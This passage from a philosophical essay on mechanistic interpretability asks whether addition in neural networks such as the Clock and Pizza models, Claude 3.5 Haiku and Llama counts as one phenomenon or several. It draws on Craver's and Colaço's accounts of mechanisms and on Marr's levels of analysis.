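Craver doubts that the third step holds in general. The same steps would imply that the self is an illusion, as the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has argued. In one visual illusion, a circle looks larger when small circles surround it. People who reach for a poker chip in the middle still open their fingers to the right width, so conscious perception and reaching seem to use different mechanisms. Craver replies that a self, like a mouse or a frog, is an entity with many capacities, and nobody expects one mechanism to produce all of them. This reply doesn't give a reason to treat addition as one phenomenon, because addition is an activity, like remembering.

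Two other examples do bear on addition. One kidney keeps working when the other is damaged, so the two have separate mechanisms, but both filter blood in the same way and nobody would say there are two kinds of filtering. Craver also imagines a capacity that needs two mechanisms, neither of which does anything intelligible alone. There may then be no sensible way to divide the capacity between them.

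Craver concludes that splitting a phenomenon requires a further difference, in context or in history. Procedural and declarative memory differ in both. People acquire skills by practising and declarative memories by encountering facts and events, and they use the two in different situations. Procedural memory also evolved earlier, since even sea slugs have it, and develops earlier in children.

The second step of the argument is also open to doubt for neural networks. Craver cites the psychologist David Plaut, who argued in 1995 that one can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when both depend on the same network. By the same reasoning, the suppression experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence of separate mechanisms for size and last digit, but not proof.

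### What a difference in mechanism can justify

Colaço goes further and argues that finding two mechanisms is usually no reason to split a phenomenon. A description of a phenomenon covers only the conditions under which it starts and its outcome, and different mechanisms can share both. Researchers who discover that different mechanisms produce what they had thought was one phenomenon should therefore suspend judgement on their description, rather than accept or reject it, and look for differences in the phenomenon's features and conditions. They should revise the description only if they find some.

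Colaço's main evidence is the history of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons after stimulation. Terje Lømo first described it in rabbits in 1966. By the end of the 1980s, researchers knew that the effect required one type of receptor in the part of the brain Lømo had studied, but that similar effects elsewhere could occur without that receptor. They did not split the phenomenon on this ground alone, but also compared what triggered each effect and how strong it was. They found, for example, that stimulation that produces one form can prevent another. Many researchers now treat these forms as separate phenomena. Researchers also found different molecular processes in the early and late phases of the original effect, but they still disagree about whether the phases differ enough in their triggers and duration to separate them.

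On this view, H.M. is a poor example of splitting by mechanism, because psychologists distinguished declarative from procedural memory by what people could do, before anyone had explained either.

Colaço and Craver mainly disagree about how far mechanisms count as evidence. Colaço presents Craver as an opponent by quoting the principle that separate realisers require separate kinds, but Craver states that principle in order to limit it. Craver also agrees that the distinction between the two kinds of memory came before the case of H.M., and the contextual differences Craver requires are close to Colaço's features and conditions. For addition, both would ask whether networks with different mechanisms also behave differently or respond to different inputs.

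A difference in mechanism can still suggest where to look for differences in behaviour. Feest (2017) argues that experimental research on cognition and behaviour aims mainly to describe and explore phenomena rather than explain them. Some interpretability research does this too. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama computes a total before naming a month, which gave a reason to sort its answers by the size of that total. Few people would have thought to do so otherwise.

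### Levels of description and multiple realisation

Philosophers have long known that one phenomenon can have several mechanisms, which they call multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates it with pain, which might occur in mammals through brain states, in suitably programmed computers through electronic states, and in extraterrestrials through states of green slime.

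Craver distinguishes multiple realisation from dissociable realisation, in which every instance has two or more independent realisers. Pain in a mammal and pain in a computer would be multiple realisation, since each has one realiser. Memory is a case of dissociable realisation, because one person has two independent mechanisms for it. For addition, the distinction is between networks that add differently from each other and a single network that contains more than one mechanism.

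David Marr's three levels of analysis, from 1982, help to specify what has several realisers. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain, each level answers a different question about a system that processes information:

| Level | Question | Answer for addition modulo 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The remainder of a + b after division by 59 |
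| Algorithmic | What representation and procedure does it use? | Points on circles, combined by adding angles or by averaging |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the procedure? | Matrix multiplications on computer chips |

Two networks can match at the computational level but differ at the other two levels. They can also share an algorithm but differ in their circuits, which are more abstract than chips but more specific than an algorithm. Whether two networks add in the same way therefore depends on the level of comparison.

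Marr held that researchers could study what a system computes independently of how it does so. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, others disagree and think evidence about lower levels should count in judging a computational explanation. Distinguishing between levels also does not, by itself, favour treating a capacity as one phenomenon. Michaelian, in *Is memory a natural kind?*, uses a three-level account to argue that memory is not one kind.

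Researchers can record every multiplication in a language model and still not know how it adds. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the idea that describing a model in terms of matrix multiplication or next-word prediction can settle questions about its causal organisation. Correct outputs are not enough to identify the mechanism either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its answers. By this standard, the Clock is not a faithful explanation of a network that averages its inputs, even if both give the same answer to every sum.

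### Why counting mechanisms involves a choice

To split phenomena by mechanism, researchers need to be able to count mechanisms. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that convention unavoidably helps determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Zhong and colleagues counted the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues counted them as one. They disagreed partly about how abstractly to describe a mechanism, and Craver argues that no level of abstraction is objectively right for counting mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku has either two or three paths for 36 + 59, depending on where one draws the line between low and moderate precision. Whether converting 14 to February is part of the addition mechanism depends on whether one wants to explain the total or the month.

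For Craver, a part belongs to a mechanism if it is relevant to some phenomenon, and that relevance is a causal fact researchers can test, so mechanisms are not imaginary. But researchers choose the phenomenon, and the mechanism's boundaries depend on that choice. Counting phenomena only by their mechanisms is therefore circular. Researchers can avoid this by also considering features and conditions, which they can often measure without first deciding where a mechanism ends.

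Philosophers who write about interpretability have reached similar conclusions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend judging a division of a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they reject the idea that only one division is the true one. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call a system opaque to someone who does not know the elements that matter for their purposes, so the same network can be opaque to one person and clear enough to another.

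Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree, since they argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation for its behaviour on a given set of inputs. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because although an explanation can be right or wrong about a network's activations on every sum, that doesn't settle whether to explain its answers to all sums together or its last digits and rough estimates separately.

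### What the criteria imply for addition

The Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues described them, occur mainly in different networks. If they are different algorithms, they are two ways of carrying out the same task. This is multiple realisation, and it is no reason to split addition modulo 59 into two phenomena. If they share one algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues argue, the multiple realisation is only at the level of circuits. Networks that differ only in the frequencies they use vary even less, because they follow the same steps.

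The best case for splitting addition into several phenomena comes from a network that is still learning. Partway through training, Nanda and colleagues' network contained both memorised answers and the beginnings of a Clock, so calling both "addition" would group recall with calculation. Memorised answers help only with the training sums, while the Clock works for any pair of numbers. The two formed at different times, and researchers can disrupt the Clock separately. This case therefore has both the contextual and historical differences that Craver requires. Colaço's criterion gives the same result, because someone who never looked inside the network could discover the difference by testing it on sums left out of its training.

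The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are different because they jointly produce one answer. For a sum such as 36 + 59, the size path and the last-digit path are parts of one mechanism. Similarly, an explanation of how people remember an event might include separate mechanisms for storing and retrieving it, but these are parts of a larger mechanism, and remembering is still a single capacity.

However, the two paths do not quite fit Craver's example of two mechanisms that do nothing intelligible alone. When Ameisen and colleagues disrupted the last-digit path, the model still produced a reasonable estimate. Estimation might therefore be a separate capacity with its own conditions. Researchers could test this by asking the model *roughly* how much 36 + 59 is. If the answer depended on the size path but not the last-digit path, there would be good reason to study estimation separately, even though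 it would still be part of the mechanism for exact sums.

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that addition should count as one phenomenon, but neither evidence of a shared mechanism nor evidence of separate ones settles the question. Craver leaves open whether scientists must merge two phenomena when they discover that the same mechanism underlies both, and mentions rusting, burning and breathing as a possible example. All three involve oxidation, but a firefighter has good reasons to distinguish them. The case for merging is stronger in Llama because researchers could move totals from one task to another and the model still used them. This supports treating the computation of a total as one phenomenon that occurs within otherwise different tasks.

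One team described GPT-J's addition as using a helix, and another described it as a bag of heuristics. These may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, attributes many disputes about mechanisms to confusing the mechanisms with scientists' representations of them. Until someone finds out whether the two teams described different mechanisms, their descriptions are not a reason to count addition in GPT-J as more than one phenomenon.

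Differences in tokenisation can justify counting addition as several phenomena, even without evidence about mechanisms. Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B must produce different first tokens for the same sum, so their tasks differ even if their circuits turn out to be alike.

### The objection that addition is a fixed function

One could object that addition differs from memory. Memory was an everyday category with vague boundaries, so neuroscientists could discover that people had drawn them badly. Addition has an exact mathematical definition, which no experiment on a neural network can change. Every network that has fully learned addition modulo 59 gives the same 3,481 answers. The phenomenon's features and conditions are therefore the same in each network, so by Colaço's criterion there is nothing to revise. Researchers who found a Clock in one network and a Pizza in another changed their minds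 about the mechanism, but the phenomenon stayed the same.

This objection is largely right for small networks that make no mistakes, but it assumes that the phenomenon is the function. Researchers want to explain what a network does, and the function describes only part of that, because a network can add correctly under some conditions and fail under others.

Function also defines the phenomenon less precisely than it seems to. To a network given arbitrary symbols, multiplication modulo 5 without zero is the same task as addition modulo 4, so anyone who distinguishes phenomena by function alone has to count the two as one. And if a network has learned only sums below 1,000, its correct answers fit both ordinary addition and addition modulo 1,000. Researchers must test the network on larger sums or look inside it to tell which description fits better.

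A defender of splitting can also reply that the networks behave differently in finer detail. Two networks may give the same answer to every problem but differ in their other logits, and therefore in their confidence and in which wrong answers they come closest to giving. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such behavioural signatures of an algorithm, especially in unusual cases and in how performance breaks down.

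### Testing the reply

The formulas for a perfect Clock and a perfect Pizza make it possible to check this. Suppose both use frequencies 3, 17 and 44 with a modulus of 59, and both multiply their logits by 100. Developers can make a model's answers more random without changing its weights by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature and then choosing an answer at random according to the resulting probabilities. The table shows how many times as probable the right answer is as the most probable wrong one:

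| Temperature | Clock, any pair | Pizza, numbers 2 apart | Pizza, numbers 26 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 10⁴⁶ | more than 900,000 | about 1,700 |
| 10 | about 42,000 | about 4 | about 2 |

At a temperature of 1, both networks would nearly always answer correctly. At 10, the Clock would still almost always be right, while the Pizza would be wrong more than half the time when the two numbers are 26 apart. The Pizza's most probable wrong answers are 21 away from the right one for numbers 2 apart, and 20 away for numbers 26 apart. The multiplier of 100 is arbitrary, but at any scale only the Pizza's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers, so someone could tell the networks apart from their behaviour alone.

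The reply works for the ideal algorithms, but trained networks support it less well. Distance irrelevance depends only on logits, so it measures behaviour in this finer sense. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that it differed only slightly between networks with constant and ordinary attention. The behaviour does vary, but the variation does not closely follow the original division into Pizzas and Clocks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* describes a network that doubled angles the way a Pizza does but had logits that looked like a Clock's. In that network a different mechanism made little difference to the behaviour, which is the possibility Colaço warns about.

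A finer grain can also separate networks that everyone would want to group together. The Clock in the table has frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Another Clock, with frequencies 6, 25 and 29, follows exactly the same steps, and its right answers lead the highest-scoring wrong answers by the same margin. But those wrong answers are 20 away from the right answer in the first network and 10 away in the second. If every difference in logits counted, there would be nearly as many phenomena as training runs. Anyone making this reply therefore needs a reason to count some differences and ignore others.

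The objection is weaker for language models because they do not compute the whole function. GPT-J got about a fifth of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong, mostly by exactly 10. An account of how GPT-J adds should explain these errors as well as the correct answers, but the definition of addition covers only the correct answers.

Llama's month questions are the clearest case in which researchers had reason to redescribe a phenomenon. Mathematically, the task is addition modulo 12, so totals of 3, 15 and 27 are equivalent. Yet the model's accuracy fell sharply once totals passed 12, and again once they passed 24. These drops are visible in the model's answers, without examining logits. "Adds modulo 12" therefore doesn't accurately describe what the model does on these prompts, and Colaço's criterion supports revising the description. The revision may not apply to other models, since Llama-3-8B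 had little trouble with similar questions.

### Choosing a grain for a purpose

On a pragmatic view, which differences matter depends on what people want to do with the results, so people with different purposes can reasonably divide addition in different ways. Some divisions are still better than others, because evidence can show whether a division serves a given purpose.

Predicting errors requires a description that separates the sums a model gets right from those it gets wrong. For Llama's month questions, this means distinguishing small totals from large ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it may mean distinguishing size from last digit on sums long enough for the model to make mistakes. For intact networks that get every sum modulo 59 right, addition can count as one phenomenon. Distinguishing a Clock from a Pizza becomes useful only when someone expects noise, damage or a high temperature.

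Anyone editing a model needs to know which tasks share parts. Changing the 28 neurons in Llama to alter its ordinary sums would probably also change its answers about months, weekdays and hours, so an editor should consider the four tasks together. An editor who wanted to improve only the answers about months would do better to work on the conversion from totals to months, but researchers have not yet found where that happens.

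Knowing which algorithm a network uses isn't always enough to modify it. The concentrated and distributed networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* appeared to add using the same waves, but the concentrated one could lose far more of its smallest neurons before it became inaccurate. Someone trying to shrink these networks would have to treat them differently, though someone explaining their answers might not.

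Comparing models requires a description that applies to all of them, which usually means a coarser one. "Adds modulo 59" works for comparing networks with different kinds of attention, because they receive the same inputs and have to produce the same outputs. "Adds three-digit numbers" works less well for comparing Llama with Gemma. It is adequate for comparing their complete answers, but not their activations just before the first answer token, because that token contains the whole sum for Llama and a single digit for Gemma.
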